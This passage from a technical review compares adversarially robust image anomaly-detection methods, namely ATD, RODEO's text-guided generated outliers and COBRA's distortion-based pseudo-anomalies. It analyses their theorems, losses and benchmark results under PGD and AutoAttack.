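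$$\begin{aligned}\min_G \max_{\mathcal{D}}\;\; &\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^+}\log \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{D}(f_\theta(x+\delta)) \\ &+ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\log\Big(1-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{D}(f_\theta(z+\delta))\Big) \\ &+ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\log\big(1-\mathcal{D}(G(u))\big)\end{aligned}$$

The first line covers false-alarm attacks. The second covers hiding attacks on borrowed outliers, which here are photographs of dishes from the Food-101 dataset. The third trains the discriminator to reject generated features, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives borrowed and generated outliers equal weight. The generator produces features rather than images because features have far fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to cover a wide range of outliers.

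The third line contains no attack. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so its output is already adversarial, and that output keeps changing during training. In the two-dimensional experiment that compared attacks on normal points and outliers, Azizmalayeri and colleagues imitated this changing output with random points that they redrew on every pass. Attacking only these points did not make outlier detection robust, and adding them to attacks on the real normal points and outliers did not move the boundary. In a version of ATD that generated images, attacking the generated images lowered the two-sided AUROC from 56.0% to 54.6%, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

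The pretrained features matter far more. Replacing HAT with an ordinary classifier cuts ATD's two-sided AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping the HAT features but training the discriminator without attacks gives 51.1%, still higher than any earlier defence in the table. Much of ATD's robustness therefore comes from adversarial training on labelled normal images, and the attacked outliers add to it.

ATD remained robust in further tests. AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in sequence, lowered the two-sided AUROC only to 68.8%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the two-sided AUROC under PGD was 55.3%.

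But these averages cover very different anomalies. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) repeated the two-sided test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 PGD steps. ATD scored 92.8% for flowers and 89.3% for handwritten digits, but 46.1% for Tiny ImageNet and 37.1% for CIFAR-100. ATD is robust mainly against anomalies that look nothing like the normal data. When *RODEO* drew both the normal data and the anomalies from CIFAR-10, with about 60% of the classes as normal, ATD scored 49.0% even without an attack.

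### Labels and a stock of outside images

Not all of these methods work in the one-class setting. ALOE trains the network to spread its output evenly over the $K$ normal classes when it sees an outlier. With only one class, the output is always 100% "normal", which already meets that target. ATOM avoids this problem because it has an extra class for outliers, so with $K = 1$ it becomes an ordinary classifier that separates normal images from outliers. ATD's discriminator also separates just two classes, but its features come from a classifier that needs class labels.

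Using outside images also has drawbacks. Someone has to remove pictures that belong to the normal classes, and the network may learn to treat unfamiliar versions of those classes as anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had shifted. Outlier exposure improved detection for most of the anomaly datasets, but not for MNIST, which looks very different from the photographs used as outliers.

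In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) consider large outlier sets impractical and train only on attacked normal images with class labels. Their method's AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over an unattacked test and five kinds of attack, is 7.5 points above ATD's. Like HAT's result, this suggests that better features for labelled classes can make up for some of the missing outliers.

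### When the borrowed images are far from the normal data

Mirzaei and colleagues tested how the choice of outliers affects ALOE and ATD. They trained both methods with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, rather than the sources in the original papers, and then replaced these with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise, keeping everything else the same. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, the replacements made both methods markedly worse, especially under attack. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this to the greater distance between the replacement outliers and CIFAR-10, an effect they also derive for a simple Gaussian case.

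They made a similar comparison in the one-class setting with their own detector, a classifier adversarially trained to separate normal images from outliers. The attacks alter both the normal images and the outliers, with a budget of 8/255 for the first three datasets and 2/255 for the others.

| Normal data | Noise outliers, no attack | Noise outliers, attacked | ImageNet outliers, no attack | ImageNet outliers, attacked |
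|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 15.2% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.7% | 15.0% | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| MNIST | 60.1% | 11.6% | 90.0% | 42.8% |
| MVTec AD | 41.9% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Head CT scans | 59.0% | 0.5% | 61.8% | 1.3% |
| Covid-19 chest images | 40.7% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 23.4% |

Noise outliers fail under attack in every test. Photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, work much better on CIFAR-10, but their closeness to the normal data may not be the only reason. When airplanes are the normal class, the test anomalies include dogs, trucks and ships, and ImageNet contains many pictures of all three. The borrowed images are then close to being examples of the test anomalies.

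Distance from ImageNet also doesn't explain the 82.0% on Fashion-MNIST, whose small grey pictures of clothes hardly resemble ImageNet photographs. Anomalies in Fashion-MNIST are other kinds of clothing with clearly different shapes, while an anomaly in MVTec AD is usually the same object with a small defect. A network can tell an intact bottle from a dog by its outline alone, so training it to separate the two doesn't require it to detect cracks.

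## Generating outliers with a text-guided image model

An image generator can turn a photograph of an intact screw into a picture of a nail or a broken screw. Unlike a photograph borrowed from another dataset, the result can keep the original's background and lighting. RODEO (Robust Outlier Detection via Exposing adaptive Out-of-distribution samples) makes its training outliers this way. In their 2024 paper on RODEO, Mirzaei and colleagues argue that outliers for adversarial training should be varied and close to the normal data, but different from it in meaning.

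### From a word to a picture

RODEO starts with the name of the normal class. Word2Vec, a model that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, supplies the 1,000 words nearest to that name. For "screw", one of them is "nail". Some neighbours mean almost the same as the name itself, so a filter removes any word that is too close to it. The filter measures closeness with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors and give an image and its own caption similar ones. The cut-off is the average distance between the names of two ImageNet classes:

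$$\tau_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \|E_T(y_i) - E_T(y_j)\|$$

Here $E_T$ is CLIP's caption encoder and $M$ is the number of names. This threshold is rather strict for a method meant to generate near outliers, because it keeps a word only if the word is at least as far from "screw" as two ImageNet names typically are from each other. The program then picks from the remaining words at random, favouring those most similar to the original name.

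The word "nail" leads to a semantic anomaly. For defects, RODEO adds fourteen fixed phrases, such as "a photo of a broken screw" and others for scratches, cracks, holes and contamination. Mirzaei and colleagues use the same phrases for every dataset, including brain scans.

The generator is a small public version of GLIDE, a diffusion model. As Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) explain in *GLIDE*, a diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to an image. To make a picture from scratch, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step. RODEO instead adds a moderate amount of noise to a normal image and has the model start removing noise from there. It picks the starting point at random, between steps 300 and 600 of 1,000 according to the main description, although the listed settings allow anything from 0 to 600. More noise changes the image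 more, so the random start adds variety.

CLIP steers the removal of noise towards the chosen phrase $c$. Each step draws the next, slightly cleaner image from

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\mu(x_t) + s\,\Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big[E_I(x_t)\cdot E_T(c)\big],\; \Sigma(x_t)\Big)$$

The diffusion model predicts the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\Sigma$. The gradient shows how to change each pixel so that the image vector $E_I(x_t)$ matches the phrase better, and $s$ sets the strength of this guidance. If the model predicts a brightness of 120 for a pixel and the guidance term is 3, the program samples the new value from a distribution centered on 123. Ordinary CLIP was trained on few noisy images, so RODEO uses a version that Nichol and colleagues trained on noisy images.

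The generated picture may still look normal, so RODEO uses CLIP to compare it with the name of the normal class and discards it if the two are too similar. The threshold is the average similarity between an ImageNet photograph and the name of a class it does not belong to. If the normal class is screws, this filter works for pictures of nails. But a scratched screw is still a screw, so the filter may discard the most convincing pictures of scratched screws and keep those that no longer look much like screws.

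CLIP may also be unreliable for scoring pictures that it helped to generate. Guidance follows a gradient to raise a network's score, much as PGD does. Nichol and colleagues found that CLIP guidance raised CLIP's score for how well pictures matched their captions more than another method did, yet people thought the other method's pictures matched better. They suspected that guidance was producing adversarial examples for CLIP. In RODEO, a picture of an intact screw that CLIP misclassifies as broken could pass the filter and enter training wrongly labelled as an anomaly.

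In the last stage, RODEO adversarially trains a classifier with an extra class for outliers and uses that class's output as the anomaly score, as in ATOM. A ten-step PGD attack alters both the normal and the generated images. RODEO generates one outlier per normal image, or up to 3,000 in total if there are very few normal images. It can generate about 10,000 small images or 1,000 large ones in an hour.

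### How far away should the outliers be?

Mirzaei and colleagues support the case for near outliers with a theorem about Gaussian data. In the theorem, normal inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, real anomalies follow $\mathcal{N}(a, I)$ and training outliers follow $\mathcal{N}(a', I)$. The attacker can move any input by a straight-line distance of up to $\epsilon$.

The classifier is trained only on normal inputs and training outliers. The best robust boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres of the two groups. The classifier therefore measures how far an input extends in the direction of $a'$ and flags it if the result exceeds $\|a'\|/2$.

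Measured in that direction, normal inputs have a mean of 0 and real anomalies have a mean of $\|a\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker pushes normal inputs up by $\epsilon$ and anomalies down by $\epsilon$. If half of the test inputs are anomalies, the average error under attack is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[1 - \Phi\Big(\frac{\|a'\|}{2} - \epsilon\Big)\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\Big[1 - \Phi\Big(\|a\|\cos\theta - \frac{\|a'\|}{2} - \epsilon\Big)\Big]$$

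where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. The first bracket is the false-alarm rate and the second is the share of anomalies missed. Moving the training outliers farther away shrinks the first and enlarges the second. Taking the derivative with respect to $\|a'\|$ shows that the total error rises whenever $\|a'\|$ exceeds $\|a\|\cos\theta$, provided that $\epsilon$ is less than half of $\|a\|\cos\theta$.

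For example, suppose the real anomalies are centred 4 units away, the training outliers lie in the same direction, and the budget is 0.5.

| Distance of training outliers | Threshold | False alarms, attacked | Missed anomalies, attacked | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% | 34.6% |

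The theorem doesn't apply to the first row because it covers only training outliers that are at least as far away as the real anomalies. Outliers at a distance of 2 are as harmful as outliers at 6, but they cause false alarms instead of missed anomalies. The best distance is that of the real anomalies, which can't be determined from normal data alone.

The theorem also explains less about the experiments than it seems to, because they measure AUROC. In the table, moving the training outliers changes only the threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is 98.3% under attack in all four rows. The direction of the outliers does affect AUROC:

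$$\text{AUROC under attack} = \Phi\Big(\frac{\|a\|\cos\theta - 2\epsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)$$

Performance falls to 76.0% when the training outliers lie at 60 degrees to the real anomalies, and to 24.0%, well below guessing, at 90 degrees. A neural network can change its features as well as its threshold, so training on distant outliers may hurt it by making it learn the wrong features, which would be more like having outliers at the wrong angle than at the wrong distance.

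### Outliers in every direction

The second theorem assumes that the normal data are nearly a single point and that all anomalies lie at a distance $\alpha$ from them. An adversary who knows the detector chooses the direction that is worst for it.

If the training outliers form one tight cluster, the best boundary is again flat. The adversary then puts the anomalies on the opposite side of the normal data. The detector misses all of them but raises no false alarms, so its average error is 50%. If the training outliers instead cover the whole sphere of radius $\alpha$, the best boundary is a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$ around the normal data. The detector then catches the anomalies wherever the adversary puts them, and its error is 0%.

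This theorem doesn't include an attack on individual inputs, although the spherical boundary would withstand any attack with a budget below $\alpha/2$. The assumption about spread is a bigger limitation. If the data has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, and the anomalies are centred 4 units away, the squared distance from the normal centre averages 3,072 for normal inputs and 3,088 for anomalies, with a standard deviation of about 79 for both. A spherical boundary barely separates them, with an AUROC of about 56% even without an attack. A detector that scored inputs by their position along the line between the two centres would reach 99.8%.

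So covering every direction is a poor substitute for knowing which ones matter. The theorem also supports DROCC's shell of outliers, which needs no text, as much as it supports RODEO. A better argument for RODEO is that words narrow the choice: "nail" and "broken screw" are guesses about where anomalies might lie. Mirzaei and colleagues write the resulting distribution of outliers as

$$p_{\text{OE}}(x) = \sum_y \int \hat p(x \mid x_0, y)\, p(x_0)\, p(y \mid y_0)\, dx_0$$

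The program samples a normal image $x_0$ and a word or phrase $y$ related to the normal label $y_0$, and the generator $\hat p$ changes the image to fit $y$.

### Results

Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO in the one-class setting on eleven datasets, including four of medical images. They attacked both normal inputs and anomalies with 1,000 PGD steps, at a budget of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. RODEO's AUROC averaged 83.7% without an attack and 63.5% under attack, where the second-best method, PrincipaLS, reached 31.7%. RODEO did no worse under AutoAttack than under PGD, averaging 63.8%.

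Adversarial training was essential for robustness to attacks. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained on the same outliers without attacking them, the AUROC for unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 87.4% to 93.1%, but the AUROC under attack fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and the other five datasets in this test.

They then changed the source of the outliers but kept the classifier and its adversarial training. This experiment includes the earlier comparison of noise with ImageNet photographs, and the averages below cover the same six datasets.

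| Training outliers | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Head CT, attacked | MVTec AD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 54.8% | 7.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.6% | 36.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet photographs blended with normal images | 62.6% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 0.5% |
| FITYMI | 56.3% | 20.6% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| GOE | 64.2% | 29.4% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 62.4% | 22.7% | 1.2% | 12.7% |
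| RODEO | 85.1% | 65.6% | 68.6% | 14.9% |

FITYMI trains a diffusion model on the normal images and stops training early, so that the generated images are recognisably flawed. GOE takes unlikely images from a pretrained generative adversarial network. Dream-OOD uses Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, and samples from unlikely regions of the space in which it represents images. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 5 billion images and RODEO's generator on 67 million, so RODEO's lead doesn't come from a generator with more training data.

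RODEO's advantage over using ImageNet photographs as outliers depends heavily on the normal data. On CIFAR-10, RODEO scores 70.2% under attack, compared with 69.3% for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet is slightly ahead, with 64.5% against 61.3%. RODEO's large gains are on datasets that look very different from ImageNet, such as MNIST, where it scores 94.6% against 42.8%. For everyday photographs, a designer could skip the generator with very little loss in performance.

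RODEO starts from both a normal image and text, and Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that it needs both. FITYMI uses only the images. Another variant, which used only text prompts, averaged 26.4% under attack on the same six datasets. But these alternatives also used different generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image or the text.

To check whether closeness and variety explain the results, Mirzaei and colleagues combine them in one measure:

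$$\text{FDC} = \ln\Big(1 + 10^4 \cdot \frac{\text{density} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{FID}}\Big)$$

FID is a distance between two collections of images. Density and coverage describe how well the generated images fill the neighbourhoods of the normal ones. RODEO has the highest FDC on all six datasets, but FDC does not reliably predict robustness. On head CT scans, ImageNet photographs have a higher FDC than the blended images (1.74 against 1.00) but a lower AUROC under attack (1.3% against 20.6%).

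RODEO can also be used when the normal classes are labelled. In this setting, training on outliers close to the normal data did not solve the problem of detecting anomalies close to it. With all of CIFAR-10 as the normal data, RODEO scored 37.8% under attack when the anomalies came from CIFAR-100 and 46.3% when they came from Tiny ImageNet, less than one point above ATD in both cases. It did much better when about 60% of the CIFAR-10 classes were normal and the rest were anomalies, scoring 62.7% compared with 32.4% for ATD.

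### The failure on MVTec AD

On MVTec AD, RODEO's AUROC under attack is 14.9%. The same classifier does slightly better with GOE's outliers, and PrincipaLS reaches 24.0% without any outliers. RODEO is weak even on unaltered images, scoring 61.5% where PatchCore, a memory-bank detector without adversarial training, scores 99.6%. These results are surprising because the fixed phrases mention scratches, breakage and contamination, all of which occur in this test set.

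On MVTec AD, the generated images apparently don't resemble the normal ones closely enough. Coverage, the share of normal images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood, is 0.09 there, compared with 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on head CT scans. The noise may be partly responsible, since it erases fine texture across the whole image and the generator replaces it with new texture. The classifier can then recognise outliers by their altered texture without learning to detect defects such as scratches.

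GLIDE's noise-aware CLIP works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are too coarse to show many small defects. Nichol and colleagues also show that even the full-size GLIDE model fails on some unusual objects, such as a car with triangular wheels, and damaged objects are often unusual in a similar way. RODEO uses a version with less than a tenth as many parameters.

A later comparison found a similar weakness in other generators. For their detector COBRA, Mirzaei and colleagues tested seven sources of outliers, though not RODEO's. Dream-OOD did best when the normal data were ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 64.1% under attack, but it reached only 36.4% on MVTec AD. They attribute this to lost pixel-level detail and a bias towards the generator's training images. The 36.4% is still almost three times what Dream-OOD's outliers achieved in RODEO's classifier, so the training method matters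 too.

### What the label and the pretrained models already know

RODEO needs the name of the normal class, which one-class methods traditionally don't use. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that an operator usually knows what the normal data show, such as healthy CT scans, and needs to supply nothing more. That seems reasonable for a factory or a hospital, but it is less clear what name would help with a class that has no everyday description. The comparison with PrincipaLS is also uneven, because PrincipaLS doesn't use the class name. However, a name and a pretrained model are not enough for robustness. EXOE, a detector that uses CLIP and the class name without adversarial training, averaged 86.5% on unaltered images and 0.3% under attack.

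A more serious objection is that anomalies are supposed to be unknown in training, but CLIP and GLIDE were trained on millions of captioned web pictures, which probably show many of the objects later used as test anomalies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, call this information leakage and warn that it can inflate results. They want tests on specialised material, such as pathology slides and satellite images, which overlaps less with CLIP's training data.

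One answer is to define an anomaly by the task. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) counts an image as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the user has chosen, even if the pretraining data included similar images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) uses the same definition. This suits a user who wants to reject everything except screws, and it helps if the model was pretrained on images of nails. But results under this definition don't show how well the detector will handle a fault that nobody has photographed or named.

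RODEO doesn't use CLIP to score test images, so any leakage must come through the generated outliers. Li and colleagues state the usual rule that training outliers must not share classes with the test anomalies. RODEO could easily break this rule on CIFAR-10. When cats are the normal class, dogs are among the test anomalies, and "dog" is an obvious neighbour of "cat". Unless the filter removes the word, the classifier trains on pictures of dogs and is then tested on detecting them. ImageNet outliers have the same problem, which may be one reason the two sources score so similarly on CIFAR-10. A fairer test would ban the names of the test anomalies from the prompts.

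The medical results are better evidence that RODEO can work without such overlap. Under attack, it scored 68.6% on head CT scans, where the anomalies are haemorrhages, and 68.4% on brain MRI scans, while training with ImageNet outliers gave 1.3% and 0.0%. None of RODEO's fixed phrases mentions bleeding, and the web pictures used to train GLIDE probably include few brain scans. However, the generated scans may work because they train the classifier to detect any disturbance in a scan, rather than because they look like disease.

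## Distorting normal images to make anomalies

Distorting a photograph of an intact object is another way to get an outlier, which researchers call a pseudo-anomaly. For example, a program can cut a square out of a photograph of a zipper, paste it elsewhere in the same picture and rotate the whole image. The result keeps the original's material, lighting and background, but no longer shows an intact zipper.

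Mirzaei and colleagues train their detector COBRA (anomaly-aware contrastive-based approach for robust anomaly detection) on pseudo-anomalies made by distorting normal images. Unlike RODEO, COBRA needs no class name, outside images or pretrained network, so information about the test anomalies can't leak in from web pictures. But it depends on someone's choice of distortions.

### Making pseudo-anomalies and filtering them

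COBRA uses about a dozen distortions. Jigsaw cuts the image into four tiles and shuffles them. CutPaste moves a square, 10% to 50% as wide as the image, to another place. Others rotate the image by up to 90 degrees, blur it, add noise, blank out a region, crop away much of the picture or blend it with another normal image. COBRA applies at least two randomly chosen distortions to each normal image, in random order.

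A single distortion can leave an image normal. *Attention Map-guided Two-stage Anomaly Detection using Hard Augmentation* (2021) gives the example of birds and airplanes, which fly in all directions and so look much the same after rotation. It finds that combining several distortions moves images further from the normal data. *A Comprehensive Augmentation Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that a distortion can be anomalous for one class but not another, and concludes that a person should choose the distortions for each class.

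COBRA uses an automatic filter instead. The program first trains a small network to recognise which distortion an image has undergone. It then passes the undistorted training images through this network and fits a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of several Gaussian clouds, to their features. The model gives every image a likelihood $\ell$, which is low for unusual features. For a distorted image $x'$, the program works out how many of the $n$ normal training images are at least as unusual:

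$$p(x') = \frac{\#\{i : \ell(x_i) \le \ell(x')\}}{n}$$

It keeps $x'$ if $p(x') < 0.05$ and otherwise distorts the original again. With 200 normal training images, it keeps $x'$ if fewer than ten of them have an equal or lower likelihood.

Training on distortions should make the features useful for this purpose. If the intact screws lie at every angle, the network can't distinguish a rotated screw from an unrotated one, so the two get similar features and the filter rejects the rotated one. If all the zippers run vertically, the network can distinguish a rotated zipper from the normal ones.

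The filter is unreliable, though. When Mirzaei and colleagues used its network on its own as an anomaly detector, the AUROC was 75.2% on MVTec AD and 64.9% on VisA, another industrial inspection dataset. The retries also weaken the filter, because about 5% of normal images would pass. If every distortion left an image looking normal, the program would still accept one as an anomaly after about 20 attempts on average.

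Some of the distortions need checking. Mirzaei and colleagues chose the blending settings to produce heavily mixed images, but they draw the mixing weight from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which gives one of the two images at least 90% of the weight about four times in five.

Removing the filter lowered the AUROC under attack by 1 to 7 percentage points on nine of ten datasets, and from 73.8% to 47.9% on VisA. The exact cut-off hardly matters, as the AUROC under attack on MVTec AD stayed between 73.9% and 75.1% with values between 0.02 and 0.20.

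### Why ordinary contrastive learning falls short

COBRA's training is a form of contrastive learning, in which two mild variations of one image should get similar features. The variations include changes of colour and crops that keep at least 80% of the picture. To write the loss, let $\text{sim}$ be the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and let

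$$e(u, v) = \exp\big(\text{sim}(f(u), f(v))/t\big)$$

The constant $t$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. For two variations $x_1$ and $x_2$ of one image, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\log \frac{e(x_1, x_2)}{\sum_k e(x_1, x_k)}$$

where the sum covers $x_2$ and the variations of every other image in the batch. The loss falls when $x_1$ and $x_2$ become more similar, and also when $x_1$ becomes less similar to everything else.

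In a batch that is half normal images and half pseudo-anomalies, about half of the other images belong to the same group as $x_1$. Mirzaei and colleagues call these same-group pairs "spurious negative pairs" and blame them for the standard loss's poor results in adversarial training.

### COBRA's loss

COBRA adds a term for the opposite pair, which consists of an image and its own distorted version $\Upsilon(x)$:

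$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COBRA}} = -\log \frac{e(x_1, x_2) - e(x_1, \Upsilon(x))}{\sum_k e(x_1, x_k)}$$

If $x$ is itself a pseudo-anomaly, $\Upsilon(x)$ is the normal image it came from. The full loss adds up this expression over both variations.

The denominator hasn't changed, so the loss still pushes normal images away from each other, but it pushes each one much harder away from its distorted version. For example, suppose that $t = 0.5$ and that $x_1$ has a similarity of 0.9 to $x_2$ and 0.3 to each of 100 other images, including its own distorted version. Differentiating the loss shows that the push away from the distorted version is about 45 times as strong as the push away from any other image. But if 50 of the other images are normal, the combined push away from them is still slightly stronger than the push away from the distorted version.

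The formula also fails when its numerator is negative, because the logarithm is then undefined. In the example, $e(x_1, x_2)$ is 6.0 and $e(x_1, \Upsilon(x))$ is 1.8, so the numerator is 4.2. If the similarity to the distorted version rises to 0.95, $e(x_1, \Upsilon(x))$ becomes 6.7 and the numerator is negative. This is likely to happen early in training, before the network has learned to separate the two groups. PGD also pushes the numerator towards zero, where the loss becomes infinite, and one more step can make it negative.

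The version Mirzaei and colleagues published at ICLR has the same formula. They also describe the loss as the standard contrastive loss plus a separate term for opposite pairs, but that term takes the logarithm of a number that is always negative. Their plots show smooth training, so the code presumably differs from the printed formula, for example by replacing negative numerators with a small positive number. Anyone who rebuilds COBRA from the formulas has to choose a fix, and the choice could affect the results.

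COBRA combines this loss with an ordinary classification loss from a second output, which learns to separate normal images from pseudo-anomalies. A ten-step PGD attack alters images from both groups to raise the combined loss, so training covers both false-alarm attacks and hiding attacks. COBRA then treats each attacked image as another variation of its original, so the network learns to give the two similar features.

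At test time, COBRA works like a memory bank for whole images. It compares the test image's features with those of every normal training image and uses the closest match:

$$A(x) = -\max_i\, \text{sim}\big(f(x), f(x_i)\big)$$

### Results

Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA with the same two-sided PGD attack as OCSDF, at a budget of 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. The table compares COBRA with the next best method under attack, ZARND, which uses features from a pretrained robust network to compare images.

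| Normal data | COBRA, no attack | COBRA, attacked | ZARND, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 89.1% | 75.1% | 30.1% |
| VisA | 75.2% | 73.8% | 24.9% |
| DAGM (artificial textures) | 82.4% | 56.8% | 17.2% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 81.3% | 56.1% | 14.6% |
| SVHN | 89.3% | 58.2% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 85.2% | 57.0% | 27.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 62.3% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | 92.8% | 96.4% | 91.2% |

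Across ten datasets, excluding MVTec AD, COBRA averages 84.1% without an attack and 65.8% under attack, compared with 39.7% for ZARND under attack. COBRA's lead is largest on defects and specialised images and small on CIFAR-10.

RODEO scores 14.9% on MVTec AD, far below COBRA at the same budget, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it leads COBRA by 70.2% to 47.4%. The scores come from separate papers, but the gap on MVTec AD is too large for differences in testing to explain easily.

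COBRA's robustness comes with lower scores on unaltered images and longer training. ReContrast, a detector without adversarial training, scores 99.5% on unaltered MVTec AD images, about ten points more than COBRA, but falls to 6.1% under attack. Adversarial training increased COBRA's training time on MVTec AD from 9 hours to 95. Without it, COBRA scored 95.2% on unaltered images and 5.8% on attacked ones, so pseudo-anomalies provide almost no protection unless training includes attacks on them.

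COBRA does worse when the normal data are more varied. With all of CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, it scored 48.7% even without an attack. With all of CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, it scored 76.0% without an attack and 63.3% under one.

### Other attacks and larger budgets

Mirzaei and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, a black-box attack, AutoAttack, an adaptive version of AutoAttack, and CAA, which combines several attacks. Across all six attacks, the AUROC ranged from 74.8% to 83.4% on MVTec AD and from 60.7% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, CAA lowered the AUROC the most, to 53.6%. One of AutoAttack's loss functions requires a model with at least three outputs, so Mirzaei and colleagues replaced that part with PGD.

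The perturbation budget affects AUROC more than the choice of attack does. On MVTec AD, AUROC falls from 75.1% at a budget of 2/255 to 56.1% at 4/255 and 34.2% at 8/255. On Fashion-MNIST, it is still 89.1% at 8/255.

COBRA is also more vulnerable when the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 55.4% under an attack that limited only the total length of the change, to 64/255. It was 62.3% under the main attack, which can make a change with a total length of up to about 222/255 but must spread it thinly across the image.

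In a few cases, the attack appears to help the detector. With carpet as the normal class of MVTec AD, the AUROC is 60.7% without an attack and 84.9% with one. With the digit 1 as the normal class of MNIST, the attack raises it from 39.9% to 99.3%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the strongest attack can't produce a higher AUROC than no attack. Either the clean scores are wrong or PGD failed badly in these cases. If the clean scores are right, COBRA's true AUROC under attack is at most 73.5% on MVTec AD and 90.4% on MNIST, where ZARND scores slightly higher.

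Khan and Krawczyk report rerunning COBRA with a 20-step attack instead of the original 1,000-step one. Their figures for MVTec AD and VisA still match the original ones to the last decimal place, so they provide little independent confirmation of the original results.

### Which parts of COBRA matter

To test the pseudo-anomalies, Mirzaei and colleagues replaced them with outliers from other sources and kept the rest of COBRA the same. The table gives the AUROC under attack.

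| Training outliers | MVTec AD | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 32.5% | 50.3% | 71.7% |
| CutPaste only | 70.8% | 43.4% | 53.8% | 78.5% |
| Rotation only | 12.9% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 82.6% |
| GOE | 25.3% | 60.4% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| Dream-OOD | 36.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% | 68.5% |
| COBRA's pseudo-anomalies | 75.1% | 57.0% | 62.3% | 89.6% |

On MVTec AD, nearly all of the robustness depends on the pseudo-anomalies. But on CIFAR-10, COBRA reaches 50.3% without any outliers, and its pseudo-anomalies add only 12 points. One likely reason is that photographs of airplanes differ enough for the network to learn useful features by telling them apart, while photographs of intact screws are nearly identical.

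On ImageNet, three of the other sources of anomalies beat COBRA's pseudo-anomalies, with Dream-OOD seven points ahead. Anomalies in this test are different kinds of object, so distorting a photograph of the normal object can't produce them, but a text-to-image model can.

The loss matters too. In the next table, every version trains on COBRA's pseudo-anomalies, and the AUROC is again measured under attack.

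| Loss | MVTec AD | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 40.4% | 45.1% | 49.6% | 78.4% |
| Standard contrastive | 58.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 82.5% |
| Supervised contrastive | 60.5% | 46.3% | 53.8% | 83.2% |
| COBRA without classification | 68.2% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 87.6% |
| COBRA with classification | 75.1% | 57.0% | 62.3% | 89.6% |

COBRA's contrastive loss beats the standard one by 5 to 10 points on all four datasets. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this to weakening the effect of spurious negative pairs, but the supervised version of the loss casts doubt on that explanation. It has no such pairs, because it uses the two group labels to pull all normal images together and all pseudo-anomalies together, yet under attack it does only about as well as the standard loss.

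The gain may come instead from comparing each image with its own distorted version. The two share a background, lighting and much of the object, so the network has to learn what the distortion changed. The supervised loss may also work less well because it forces very different pseudo-anomalies, such as blurred and shuffled images, to have similar features.

### Do the distortions resemble the test defects?

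COBRA never trains on real defects, but its designers knew what industrial defects look like. *CutPaste* (2021), which introduced the cut-and-paste distortion for anomaly detection, cites cracks in bottles and twists in toothbrushes as typical anomalies and aims to create similar "local irregular patterns". Its examples come from MVTec AD, the dataset on which COBRA does so well. *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) reports that distortions that mimic real defects work particularly well for anomalies in part of an image.

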